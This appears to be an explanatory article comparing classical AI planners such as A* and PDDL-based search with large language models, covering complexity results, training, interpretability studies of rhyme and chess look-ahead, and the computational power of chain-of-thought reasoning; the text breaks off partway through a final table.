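# Reasoning, planning and consistency in large language models, compared with classical AI systems

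## How classical planners and language models work

In artificial intelligence, planning means finding a sequence of actions that turns a given starting situation into a desired one. Reasoning is broader and means reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow from one another. For decades, the standard way to give a machine either ability was to write an explicit model of some small world and have a program search it. Many of these programs come with proofs of what they can do. A classical planner, for example, takes a formal description of actions, a starting state and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, instead produce text one small piece at a time from numerical parameters learned in training, and nobody has written a planning procedure into them.

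Researchers disagree about whether language models plan and reason. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, argued that they do not, and that they instead retrieve approximate matches from an enormous body of text, which can pass for reasoning. Farajtabar and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, reported that models trained to write out long reasoning lost all accuracy once puzzles passed a certain complexity. But Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 tasks, slightly more than the 234 solved by the strongest classical planner they tried. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) still cites evidence that language models cannot plan reliably, but the evaluations it cites cover no models newer than the generation of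 OpenAI's o1, from 2024. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) called the science far from settled, two months after a general-purpose OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics.

### Result, method and reliability

Part of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one. The first, about results, is whether a given answer is correct, such as whether a plan is valid or a sum is right. A checking program can often settle this for a single answer without any theory of how the system found it. The second, about method, is whether the procedure behind the answer would also work on other problems of the same form, including larger ones and ones with unfamiliar names. The third, about reliability, is how often the system succeeds when someone runs it again or gives it the next problem.

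A system can get the right result without using a method that works on other problems. A student who has memorised the solutions in a question bank, for example, will fail on the first new question. Kambhampati's example is the interview puzzle of why manhole covers are round. Interviewers could learn something about a candidate's reasoning from the answer when the puzzle was new, but now a good answer mostly shows that the candidate has practised. Conversely, a planner may use a method that applies to every problem that can be written in its input language and still run out of memory on the one at hand.

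The disputants are partly answering different questions. Corrêa and colleagues measure results by counting the tasks for which a system returned a valid plan. Kambhampati says he wants to know whether models do principled reasoning, not whether their answers are correct. The sceptical passage in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* is about reliability. The two kinds of system also fail in different ways, which a single success rate does not show. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, describe a "hard wall" for classical planners, a problem size at which the search space becomes too large to handle within the time limit. Language models instead have a range of sizes in which they solve some very large problems perfectly and fail on others about as large.

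### A planning task written down

*On Using Admissible Bounds for Learning Forward Search Heuristics* (2023) gives the standard definition of a planning problem, which has four parts: a set P of facts that can be true or false, a set A of actions, an initial state I listing the facts true at the start, and a goal G listing the facts that must be true at the end. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before it can be taken, and effects, which are facts it makes true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions are true when it is taken and every fact in G is true at the end.

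Researchers have used toy blocks on a table to illustrate this for half a century. The starting state contains five facts: block C is on block A, A is on the table, block B is on the table, nothing is on C, and nothing is on B. The goal is a tower, described by two facts: A is on B, and B is on C. A hand can move one block at a time, and only a block with nothing on top of it. The action "move C from A to the table" has as preconditions that C is on A and that nothing is on C. It makes two facts true (C is on the table, nothing is on A) and one false (C is on A). Helmert (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, a lecture course at the University of Basel, uses the same arrangement with numbered blocks and assigns each move a cost of 1.

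Planning researchers write such descriptions in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL description has two files. The domain file defines the types of object, the possible relations among them and the actions. The task file names the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. One domain file for parcel delivery works for any number of delivery tasks with different cities and trucks. The common PDDL version of the blocks problem splits each move into two actions, picking a block up and putting it down, so a three-move plan has six actions. Plan lengths from publications that count steps differently are comparable only after conversion.

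Classical planning assumes a known starting state, actions that always have their stated effects, and no other agents. Game programs drop the last assumption and also search through an opponent's replies. Decision theory handles uncertain effects by comparing the expected utility of actions.

### Searching with A*

The blocks problem can be pictured as a map in which every arrangement of blocks is a place and every legal move is a road from one place to another, so planning means finding a route. A program searches this map better with a heuristic, a rule that estimates how far a state is from the goal, than by exploring blindly. The best-known algorithm that uses a heuristic is A* (pronounced "A star"), which Hart, Nilsson and Raphael introduced at the Stanford Research Institute in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (1968).

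A* keeps a list of open states, which it has reached but not yet examined. For each it computes

f = g + h

where g is the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to that state and h is the heuristic's estimate of the cost still to come. At every step A* takes the open state with the smallest f, stops if that state satisfies the goal, and otherwise generates all the states that one action can reach from it. Examining a state in this way is called expanding it. If a cheaper path to an already examined state turns up, A* opens that state again.

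In the blocks example, h is the number of goal facts that are not yet true. At the start, g = 0 and neither goal fact is true, so h = 2 and f = 2. The run goes as follows.

| Step | State that A* expands | g | h | f | New open states, with their f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C on A; B alone | 0 | 2 | 2 | B on C on A (2); all three on the table (3); C on B, A alone (3) |
| 2 | B on C on A | 1 | 1 | 2 | none |
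| 3 | all three on the table | 1 | 2 | 3 | B on C, A alone (3); A on B, C alone (3); A on C, B alone (4); B on A, C alone (4) |
| 4 | B on C; A alone | 2 | 1 | 3 | A on B on C (3) |
| 5 | A on B on C | 3 | 0 | 3 | goal reached |

The first choice, putting B on C, is a mistake. It makes one of the two goal facts true at once, so the resulting state has the lowest f. But A is now at the bottom of a tower of three, and the only legal move is to take B off again, which leads back to the start by a longer path, so step 2 adds nothing. The lowest f among the open states is now 3, and A* expands one of the states with that value, the one with all the blocks on the table, which looked no closer to the goal than the start did. From there it finds the plan: C to the table, B onto C, A onto B. Several states tie at f = 3 along the way, and A* may expand them in any order, except that a goal state always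 goes first. In the worst order, it would expand two more states before it finished.

The heuristic in this run, the count of unmet goals, is crude. *FFRob* (2016), a work on robot planning, calls this count an exceptionally poor estimate because a single goal may take many actions to achieve. In the blocks example, h is 1 in the state that misled the search, but the true distance to the goal is four moves.

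A better and widely used idea, called delete relaxation, is to solve an easier version of the problem in which actions never make any fact false. In that version, a block stays free once it is free, and a goal fact stays true once it is true. Counted by hand, the shortest relaxed plan from the start has three actions, which matches the true distance. From the misleading state it also has three, although the true distance is four. With these values the misleading state gets f = 1 + 3 = 4, and A* never expands it. The search goes directly from the start to the empty-handed arrangement on the table and then to the goal. Finding the shortest relaxed plan can itself take a lot of computation in large problems, so planners usually use an approximation.

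Other heuristics rely on landmarks, which are facts that every possible plan must make true at some point. "Nothing is on A" is a landmark here, since nobody can move A until that is true. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* distinguishes reasoning about single steps from reasoning about the whole state space. The first covers whether an action can be carried out now and what state it leads to. The second covers questions such as whether the goal can still be reached and which landmarks lie on the way. Modern planners combine both in a single search. The distinction is also useful for language models, because a system could be good at one kind of reasoning and bad at the other.

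### What the proofs guarantee

The count of unmet goals is a crude heuristic, but in this example it never overestimates the number of moves left. A move puts one block in one new place, so it can make at most one of the two goal facts true, and two unmet facts need at least two moves. A heuristic is admissible if it never overestimates the remaining distance to the goal. Hart and colleagues proved that A* with an admissible heuristic finds a shortest path, provided that a path exists and every step has at least some fixed positive length.

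The proof is by contradiction. Suppose A* is about to stop at a goal that it reached by a higher-cost path than necessary. Some open state lies on an optimal path from the start to a goal, and A* has already reached that state by the optimal route, so its g is exact. Its h is at most the true remaining cost, so its f is at most the cost of the whole optimal path, which is less than the f of the goal A* is about to stop at. But A* always takes the open state with the smallest f, so it would take this state first, which contradicts the supposition. In the blocks run, A* stopped when the goal had f = 3 and no open state had a lower f, so no plan of two moves can exist.

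In Hart and colleagues' example of road travel, the straight-line distance to the destination is an admissible h, because no road is shorter than the straight line. If h were too high for some town on the best route, A* could return another route without exploring that town. Setting h to zero everywhere is also admissible, but gives the search no guidance. The closer h comes to the true cost from below, the fewer states A* generally expands. Hart and colleagues showed that, under a further mild assumption, no other algorithm with the same guarantee and the same information about the problem expands fewer states.

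Besides guaranteeing a shortest plan, a search method can be sound, meaning that every plan it returns is valid, and complete, meaning that it finds a plan whenever one exists, given enough time and memory. A* is sound because it only follows legal actions from one state to the next. It is complete on a finite map because it searches until it finds the goal or has no open states left, which happens only if no plan exists. Optimal planners look for a lowest-cost plan, while satisficing planners accept any valid plan. Satisficing planners often use inadmissible heuristics, which give up the guarantee of a shortest plan to make the search faster.

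Soundness guarantees only that a plan is correct for the problem as described. If the description of a delivery problem leaves out fuel, a sound planner can return a plan that fits the description but would leave the truck out of fuel halfway.

### What the guarantees cost

Three blocks can stand in 13 different arrangements. Helmert counts 501 arrangements for five blocks, 58,941,091 for ten, and about 589 million billion for eighteen. A good heuristic keeps the search away from most of these states, but often not from enough of them, so a complete planner can still run out of time. Bohnet and colleagues ran A* with a strong admissible heuristic on four series of large blocks problems, and it solved none of them within 60 seconds. That is a short limit, but Corrêa and colleagues gave their planners 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task, and the best of them still left 126 of 360 tasks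 unsolved, even though it needed only to find any valid plan.

The difficulty of a planning problem depends heavily on whether any plan will do or the plan must be as short as possible. Any blocks problem can be solved by putting every block on the table and then building the goal towers from the bottom up, which takes time proportional to the number of blocks. Finding a shortest plan for the same problem is NP-complete, so every known method has a worst-case running time that grows explosively with the number of blocks. The simple method always works, but only for blocks problems, so using it to solve a thousand of them is little evidence that a program can plan in general.

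Planning in general is harder. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a task has a plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes, and the complete problems are the hardest in the class. Bylander's argument for why this much memory suffices also shows why the search can take so long. To check whether a plan of at most N steps leads from one state to another, the program tries every possible state as a halfway point and checks whether half the steps suffice to reach it and half to go on from it. It then splits each half in the same way. It needs to remember only one halfway point per level, and the number of levels is about the logarithm of N. But N can be enormous, because n facts allow up to 2ⁿ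 states and the shortest plan may have to pass through a large share of them.

Planning remains PSPACE-complete even if every action has only two preconditions and two effects. Bylander concluded that a planner meant for every domain had poor prospects, even when the starting state is fully known and actions always have their intended effects. These results concern the worst case, and he explicitly allowed that heuristic methods might solve most instances efficiently. The success of later planners on competition problems is consistent with this. But unless a long-standing conjecture in mathematics is false, no program, including any language model, can solve all planning problems quickly.

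Kambhampati divides planning into acquiring knowledge of a domain (which actions exist, what they need and what they change) and assembling that knowledge into a plan that can be carried out. A classical planner does only the assembling, so somebody also has to write the domain model. This takes a few lines for blocks but may take specialists months for a hospital, an office or a kitchen, and the planner can't take into account anything they forget. The work of writing the model, more than the running time, has kept classical planners within well-defined industrial and scientific tasks.

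### How a language model writes

A language model can take the blocks problem in plain English, in PDDL, or in a mixture of the two with spelling mistakes. A separate program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Each token becomes a long list of numbers, and these lists pass through the layers of a neural network. Each layer combines information from earlier positions in the text and transforms it using learned parameters. Finally, the network scores every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next position.

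One such run through the network is a forward pass. A simple formula turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is a setting known as the temperature. A low T concentrates the probability on the tokens with the highest scores, and a high T spreads it out. The software then draws one token according to these probabilities, which is sampling, or simply takes the most probable one, which is greedy decoding. It appends the token to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. This continues until the network produces a token that marks the end.

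Suppose the answer so far is the word "Move", and the network gives C a probability of 60 per cent and B a probability of 30 per cent (the numbers are invented). Most runs continue with C, which begins the right plan. About three in ten continue with B, the same mistake that A* made in its first step. A* keeps a list of the alternatives and their costs, and its rules force it to return to them. The loop that produces text keeps no such list. B becomes part of the input to every later forward pass, and the model can only continue from there. It may write that B was a bad move and start again, if its training has made that continuation probable, but the procedure doesn't require it to.

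The example also shows why the same language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. The reliability of a planner with fixed settings depends mostly on how problems vary, but a language model's answers can also vary between runs on the same problem because the model samples its output.

### How a language model acquires its parameters

Most of the training is pretraining. The developers take a very large collection of text and have the network predict each token from the ones before it. For a text with the tokens x₁, x₂, … they compute the loss

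L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

which is small when the network gave high probability to the tokens that actually came next. An optimisation program then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nothing in the formula mentions truth, logic or goals. Whatever the network acquires of them, it acquires because it helps to predict text, and text contains a great many proofs, recipes, travel itineraries and solved blocks problems.

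This is the basis of Kambhampati's scepticism. He calls language models "n-gram models on steroids", after an older technique that predicts the next word from counts of short word sequences. He estimates that the model behind the first ChatGPT was roughly a 3,001-gram model, since it predicted each token from about 3,000 earlier ones. The comparison is a fair description of the model's input and output, but it is less informative about the computation between them. A table of counts for sequences of 3,000 tokens would have more entries than atoms in the universe, and nearly all of them would be empty, so the network has to compute its predictions for new texts in some other way. One cannot tell from the training objective whether that computation resembles looking up similar cases or something closer to working through a problem, so one has to examine the network or test its behaviour.

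After pretraining, developers train the model further on examples of good answers and on people's judgements, so that it responds to requests instead of merely continuing them. A model can also write text before its answer, called a chain of thought. Some researchers prefer the term "intermediate tokens", which does not presuppose that the text is thought. Models produced such chains on request before anyone trained them specially for it. Reasoning models go through a further training stage, which matters more for planning. Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning in this stage to make the chains long and effective, on problems whose answers a program can check: mathematics with known solutions, computer code with tests, or plans that a validator can run.

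In a common version of a training step, the model writes several chains and answers for the same problem, for example eight. A checking program gives each correct answer 1 and each wrong answer 0. If two of the eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct attempts are 0.75 above it and the others 0.25 below. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the two correct attempts more probable and those in the six wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these differences. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the differences are zero and the problem leads to no change in the parameters. Over very many problems, the model comes to write more often in ways that tend to lead to correct answers, such as checking a result, listing the current state after each move, or abandoning an approach.

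In this version the reward depends only on the final answer, so a chain of reasoning that contains a false step but reaches the correct answer gets the same reward as a valid proof. Training therefore improves results directly, and improves the method only to the extent that better methods produce more correct answers on the training problems. The improvement in method may still be large. In the comparison by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-4.1 solved 20 of the 360 tasks and GPT-5 solved 205. They think training for reasoning likely explains the increase, but they could not test this because the two models also differed in other ways.

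Chains of thought also change how much computation a model uses. A single forward pass takes the same number of layers whether the next token is trivial or decisive, so a model can do more computation on a hard problem only by writing more tokens. Bohnet and colleagues describe these tokens as room for searching and keeping track of the state before the model produces a plan. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its entire allowance of 65,536 tokens on one task. Language models also need far more hardware than classical planners. The planners in that comparison ran on one processor core and typically finished within seconds when they succeeded, while DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-processor memory to run.

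The table sets the two designs side by side, for a language model working alone, without a planner or other software to call on.

| | Classical planner | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Where the world model sits | In a PDDL description that people write and can inspect | In the learned parameters, plus whatever the prompt states |
| What does the searching | An explicit algorithm such as A*, with a list of open states and a heuristic | No separate search procedure; any trying out and turning back happens inside the network or in the chain of thought |
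| What is guaranteed | Soundness; with suitable algorithms also completeness and a shortest plan, given enough time and memory | Neither soundness nor completeness; a separate validator can check a finished plan |
| What input it accepts | Only a complete formal description | Ordinary language, PDDL, incomplete or informal descriptions |
| What it costs | Human work on the model; often seconds on one processor core, but explosive growth in the worst case | Very expensive training; large graphics-processor clusters for every answer, and more tokens for harder problems |

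## What a language model computes before it writes a word

The text-generation loop does not store alternative continuations, so a language model that looks ahead without writing anything down must do so within the forward pass, the computation that produces each token. Computer scientists have proved limits on what one pass can compute, and other researchers have looked inside trained networks for signs of words and chess moves several steps ahead.

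### A fixed number of layers

Almost all current language models are transformers, neural networks whose layers each process every position in the text at the same time. The layers run one after another because each takes its input from the one before. A network with 80 layers is therefore limited to 80 successive rounds of computation before it produces a token, however much it computes in parallel within each round. The search algorithm A* has no fixed limit on the number of steps it can take before returning an answer.

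In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) worked out what this limit excludes. Their proof uses circuits of threshold gates, each of which compares the number of its inputs that are 1 with a fixed number. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. A problem belongs to the class TC⁰ if threshold circuits of some constant depth solve it for inputs of every length, with a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the length. They proved that such circuits can reproduce everything a transformer does in one forward pass, so no transformer can solve a problem outside TC⁰ in a single pass.

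TC⁰ includes multiplying long numbers and sorting lists, but it probably excludes Horn satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a list of facts and rules such as "if A and B are true, then C is true" leads to a contradiction. A short program solves this by applying one rule after another. Nobody has found a way to apply a long chain of such rules in a constant number of parallel rounds, and most theorists believe that none exists, though they have not proved it. Delete relaxation, the simplification from which planners derive heuristics, leads to the same kind of problem, because it turns every action into a rule that only adds facts. The general planning problem, which Bylander showed to be PSPACE-complete, is provably outside TC⁰, because TC⁰, in the version Merrill and Sabharwal use, has been proved smaller than PSPACE.

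The theorem assumes that the precision of the network's internal numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length, a generous assumption because real networks use a fixed 16 or 32 bits. It concerns exact solutions for sufficiently long inputs, so a model may still solve every short problem and many long ones. It also covers only a single pass, so it doesn't apply to a model that reads its own earlier output, as in a chain of thought. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that the limit comes from the parallelism that makes transformers fast to train on modern hardware, and that any equally parallel design would probably have a similar limit.

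### Learning to search a graph

How far a network can search within this limit depends on the method it has learned. A common test is graph connectivity, in which the input lists the links between nodes and the network must decide whether a route leads from one node to another. A 12-layer network that followed one link per layer could check only routes of up to about 12 links.

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2024) found a faster method in transformers trained on this task. At each node's position, the model stores the set of nodes that can be reached from that node, and each layer merges these sets. On a route A–B–C–D–E, the first layer can record at A that B is one link away, and at C that D is one link away. The second layer extends A's set to C and C's set to E. The third adds C's set to A's, which now includes E, four links away. The reach roughly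 doubles with each layer. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proved that it can triple in a simplified transformer, so L layers are enough for graphs whose most distant connected nodes are up to 3ᴸ links apart, which is 9 links with two layers and 81 with four. The number of layers must still grow with the logarithm of the graph's size, according to theoretical work cited in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025), so no single network can handle graphs of every size.

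Even when a suitable network exists, training may not find it. Saparov and colleagues trained transformers to search graphs. The models learned to do this only with the right distribution of training examples, and they had more difficulty as the graphs grew. Making the models larger did not help, and they still struggled on larger graphs when they could write intermediate steps. Ye and colleagues offer an explanation for such failures. Training on graphs that a network can handle favours the exact algorithm, but training on graphs too large for it favours a shortcut based on how many links each node has. When they restricted the training data to graphs the network could handle, standard transformers learned the exact algorithm too.

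Merging sets in this way also requires the input to contain the whole map, with a position for every node. For most planning tasks that map is far too large to write out, so a network that could solve graph connectivity would still need another method for planning.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

Ordinary writing sometimes requires looking ahead too. The second line of a rhyming couplet has to end in a word that both rhymes and makes sense, and a writer who thinks about the rhyme only at the last moment may find that no word fits. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from their employer Anthropic, writes rhyming couplets. They expected the model to improvise, choosing the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

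The researchers first trained a substitute for part of the network that is easier to interpret. It describes the network's internal activity using 30 million features. Few are active at any moment, and many respond to one recognisable concept, such as a word or a sound. The researchers traced which features had contributed to a given output, then tested the resulting hypotheses by changing those features in Claude itself.

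After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before Claude began the second line, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". Later forward passes can use what earlier ones computed, so a candidate word at the line break can influence the whole line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Claude ended on "habit" much more often and changed the words before it, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green" from another poem, the last word changed only if they did so at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word in 70 per cent of cases, often with a sentence that suited it, such as "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

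The method works only in some cases. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems, either because their substitute model failed to capture them in the rest or because Claude does not always plan. Across all the behaviours they studied, tracing gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts, and the examples they published are successes. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment because Claude's parameters are not public, so later studies used open models.

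Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for planning. An internal representation of a future word must cause the model to write that word later (forward planning) and to write suitable words before it (backward planning). Their simplest test uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must choose between "a" and "an" before writing "accountant". They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that called for it, and switching off the "accountant" features made "an" less likely. They found little backward planning in couplets. The models showed little sign of preparing for the rhyme until near the end of the second line, when features that respond to the approaching end of a line caused them to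 retrieve the rhyming sound from the first line.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion after testing 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the internal activity at the end of lines with one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and added the difference to the activity at the end of a new first line. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Google's Gemma 2 9B normally continued with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With this difference added, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To test whether the middle of the line had prepared for the rhyme, they removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model complete what remained. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than expected by chance. Kambhampati has argued that a system that spends constant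 time on each token cannot be reasoning in a principled way. Maar and colleagues reply that rhyming needs only a simple, heuristic kind of planning, like the kind people use when they speak.

The intervention worked in all 23 models at the last word of the first line, but the second line has to rhyme with that word, so intervening there may only change what the model looks up later. An effect at the line break, as in Claude, is better evidence that the model chose a rhyme in advance. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect there only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

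In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, up to 63 per cent of completions then rhymed with the other poem. Almost nothing changed in any other model they tested, including Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, even though a simple classifier could predict the coming rhyme from activity at the line break in the largest models of each family. Evidently, a model can hold information at a position without using it there. Size alone does not explain the difference, because the effect appears in a model with 9 billion parameters but not in one with 70 billion. In ordinary prose, the classifier predicted the token eight places ahead, about the average distance from line break to rhyme, no better than word frequencies did. The models seem to store information about later words only where the text requires it.

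Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, found no sign that four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters choose a rhyme at the line break. In one series of tests on Gemma 2 2B, adding a feature for a rhyme word at the line break made that word the first of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but did not change the rhyme at the end. A second test on the same model replaced all the activity at the line break, so it did not depend on finding the right features. The rhyme changed to the new family in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the intervention, a difference small enough to be chance. Jacopin regards the results as a boundary condition on the planning reported in Claude 3.5 Haiku, not a refutation of it, because the four models are far smaller.

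Some models select a word or a sound several tokens before they write it, but a classical plan requires much more than that.

### Chess with and without search

Chess allows a more direct comparison, because programs that search can play against networks that do not. The classical search method is minimax. The program considers each of its own moves, each reply, each answer to that reply and so on to some depth, and estimates how good the final positions are. It then works backwards, giving each position where the opponent is to move the value of the reply that is worst for the program, and each position where the program is to move the value of its best move.

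Suppose one move leaves the program a 50 per cent chance of winning after the opponent's best reply. If the program then finds that a second move allows a reply that leaves it 20 per cent, it can reject that move without examining the other replies, because a sensible opponent will leave it at most 20 per cent. This shortcut is called alpha-beta pruning. Stockfish, the strongest chess engine according to *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), relies on it.

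AlphaZero, from Google DeepMind, and the open-source Leela Chess Zero use Monte Carlo tree search instead. A neural network gives each move a probability P and each position an estimated value. The program repeatedly walks down the tree of possible moves, and at each position it takes the move with the highest

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average result of earlier walks through that move, n is the number of those walks, N is the number of walks through the position, and c is a constant. The second term is large for moves that the network rates highly and the program has seldom tried. When a walk reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the program adds this estimate to the averages along the path. After several hundred walks it plays the move it has tried most often.

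In the Google DeepMind study *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network can play chess without any such search. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, spending 50 milliseconds on each. Producing the resulting 15 billion or so estimates would take a single machine 8,864 days. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the estimates. To choose a move, the network evaluates each legal move in a separate forward pass, and the program plays the one with the highest value without generating the opponent's replies.

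Against people on the website Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games, which is grandmaster level. Memorisation can't explain this, because nearly every game soon reaches positions that aren't in the training data. But in a tournament among programs, its rating was 412 points below that of the Stockfish version used to train it. By the usual rating formula, a player that far behind can expect to score about 9 per cent against the stronger player.

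| Program | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 270 million parameters | None | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | None | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 walks | Monte Carlo tree search | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | None | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 walks | Monte Carlo tree search | 2858 | 99.6% |
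| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move (the teacher) | Alpha-beta | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 s per position | Alpha-beta | 2935 | 100.0% |

The tournament ratings are comparable only with one another, and the programs differ in training and in how much of the game's history they receive. But search added more than 400 points to the value networks of both AlphaZero and Leela. The two versions of Stockfish use about the same time per position. The version used as the teacher had to spend 50 milliseconds on each of roughly 30 legal moves, while the other could concentrate on the promising ones and finished 224 points higher.

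Ruoss and colleagues use the word "amortized" because Stockfish does the computationally intensive search before play, when it labels the training data, and the network then replaces that search with a quick estimate. The estimate can be very good, but a program that acts on it directly will play a wrong move whenever the estimate favours one. The heuristic in A* is also an estimate, but the search can recover when it favours a wrong move, as it did in the blocks example. A language model that names the right first move in a blocks problem without writing anything else may be using a trained estimate, like the chess network, and the correct answer alone does not show whether it considered any alternatives.

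Ruoss and colleagues also tested one general language model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, by giving it the moves of the game as text. It reached a rating of 1755 against other programs on Lichess and solved 66.5 per cent of the puzzles. A version of their own network with only 9 million parameters reached 2054 and solved 88.9 per cent. They left out GPT-4 because in earlier tests it had struggled to finish a game without making an illegal move. These results are for models from 2023 and do not show how well models play chess in 2026.

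### Look-ahead inside a chess network

A network that plays without an external search may still look ahead within its layers. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for this in the part of Leela that proposes moves. It has 15 layers and processes each of the 64 squares much as a language model processes a token. In one of their puzzles, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black has to capture it with a pawn, and a white rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activity at h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

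To test this across thousands of puzzles, they made a small change to each board, such as removing a piece, that greatly affected Leela's preferred move but had little effect on a weaker version of the network. They ran the network on both boards and copied the activity at a single square from the changed run into the original one. Copying the tenth-layer activity at the destination of the third move (h4 in the example) weakened the preference for the correct move enough that a probability of 50 per cent would fall to 13 per cent. The strongest effect at any other square was on average less than a third as large, excluding the changed square and the destination of the first move, which affect the output directly.

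They also found an attention head, a component that moves information between positions, that often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. When they blocked this single connection, the network's preference for the correct move fell sharply in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple classifier could also predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's activity with 92 per cent accuracy.

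Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles in which look-ahead was especially likely. From 900,000 candidates, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and the weaker version did not. They do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. Their tests also follow only the correct line of play, so they are not evidence that the network compares many lines as minimax does. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that preferences from training can override look-ahead, so a network may represent the winning line and still choose another move.

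## What writing out intermediate steps adds

A model that writes a chain of thought can do more computation than a single forward pass allows, because each token it writes becomes input to the next pass. Theorists have worked out fairly precisely how much computing power this adds. Researchers have separately tested whether the computation depends on the words in the chain, by replacing them with unrelated words or dots and by cutting the chain short.

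### Serial work grows with length

An 80-layer network solving a Horn satisfiability problem, for example, has 80 rounds to apply the if-then rules before it must answer. If it first writes down one conclusion, such as "C is true", later passes take those words as input and have another 80 rounds to build on them. Writing a thousand tokens allows up to 80,000 successive rounds.

Later passes can also use the internal activity at earlier positions, but each layer receives only the activity from the layer below. A result passed along this way moves up the network each time it is used, so it can't go through more than 80 rounds. Only a written token takes a result from the top of the network back to the bottom. Since a token is a single choice from the vocabulary, the model has to break a long calculation into steps small enough to write down.

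### What a chain of a given length can compute

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, compared this process with a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, which reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape. Let TIME(t) be the class of problems that such a machine solves in on the order of t steps, and CoT(t) the class that some transformer solves by writing on the order of t tokens. For inputs of length n they proved that

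TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

where the right-hand side leaves out logarithmic factors. The left half means that a transformer can reproduce t steps of any Turing machine by writing t tokens. The right half means that a transformer writing t tokens never achieves more than a machine could in about t² + n² steps. The square arises because each new token looks back at all the earlier ones.

To prove the left half, they constructed a transformer in which each token records one step of the machine. The difficult part is looking up what the machine last wrote at the current place on the tape, which the transformer must do before each step by finding an earlier token with the same tape position. Attention, the operation by which a transformer gathers information from earlier tokens, computes averages, so a count of 3 appears as 3/10 at the tenth token and as 3/15 at the fifteenth. The transformer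 therefore forms the vector (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i), where x is the count and i is the number of tokens so far, and scales it to length 1. The result depends only on x, and the inner product of two such vectors is 1 only if they have the same x.

The table lists what follows for chains of different lengths. Several entries depend on standard conjectures in complexity theory.

| Tokens written, for an input of length n | What transformers can solve |
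|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more; still not whether a route exists in a network of one-way links |
| About n | Also everything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise |
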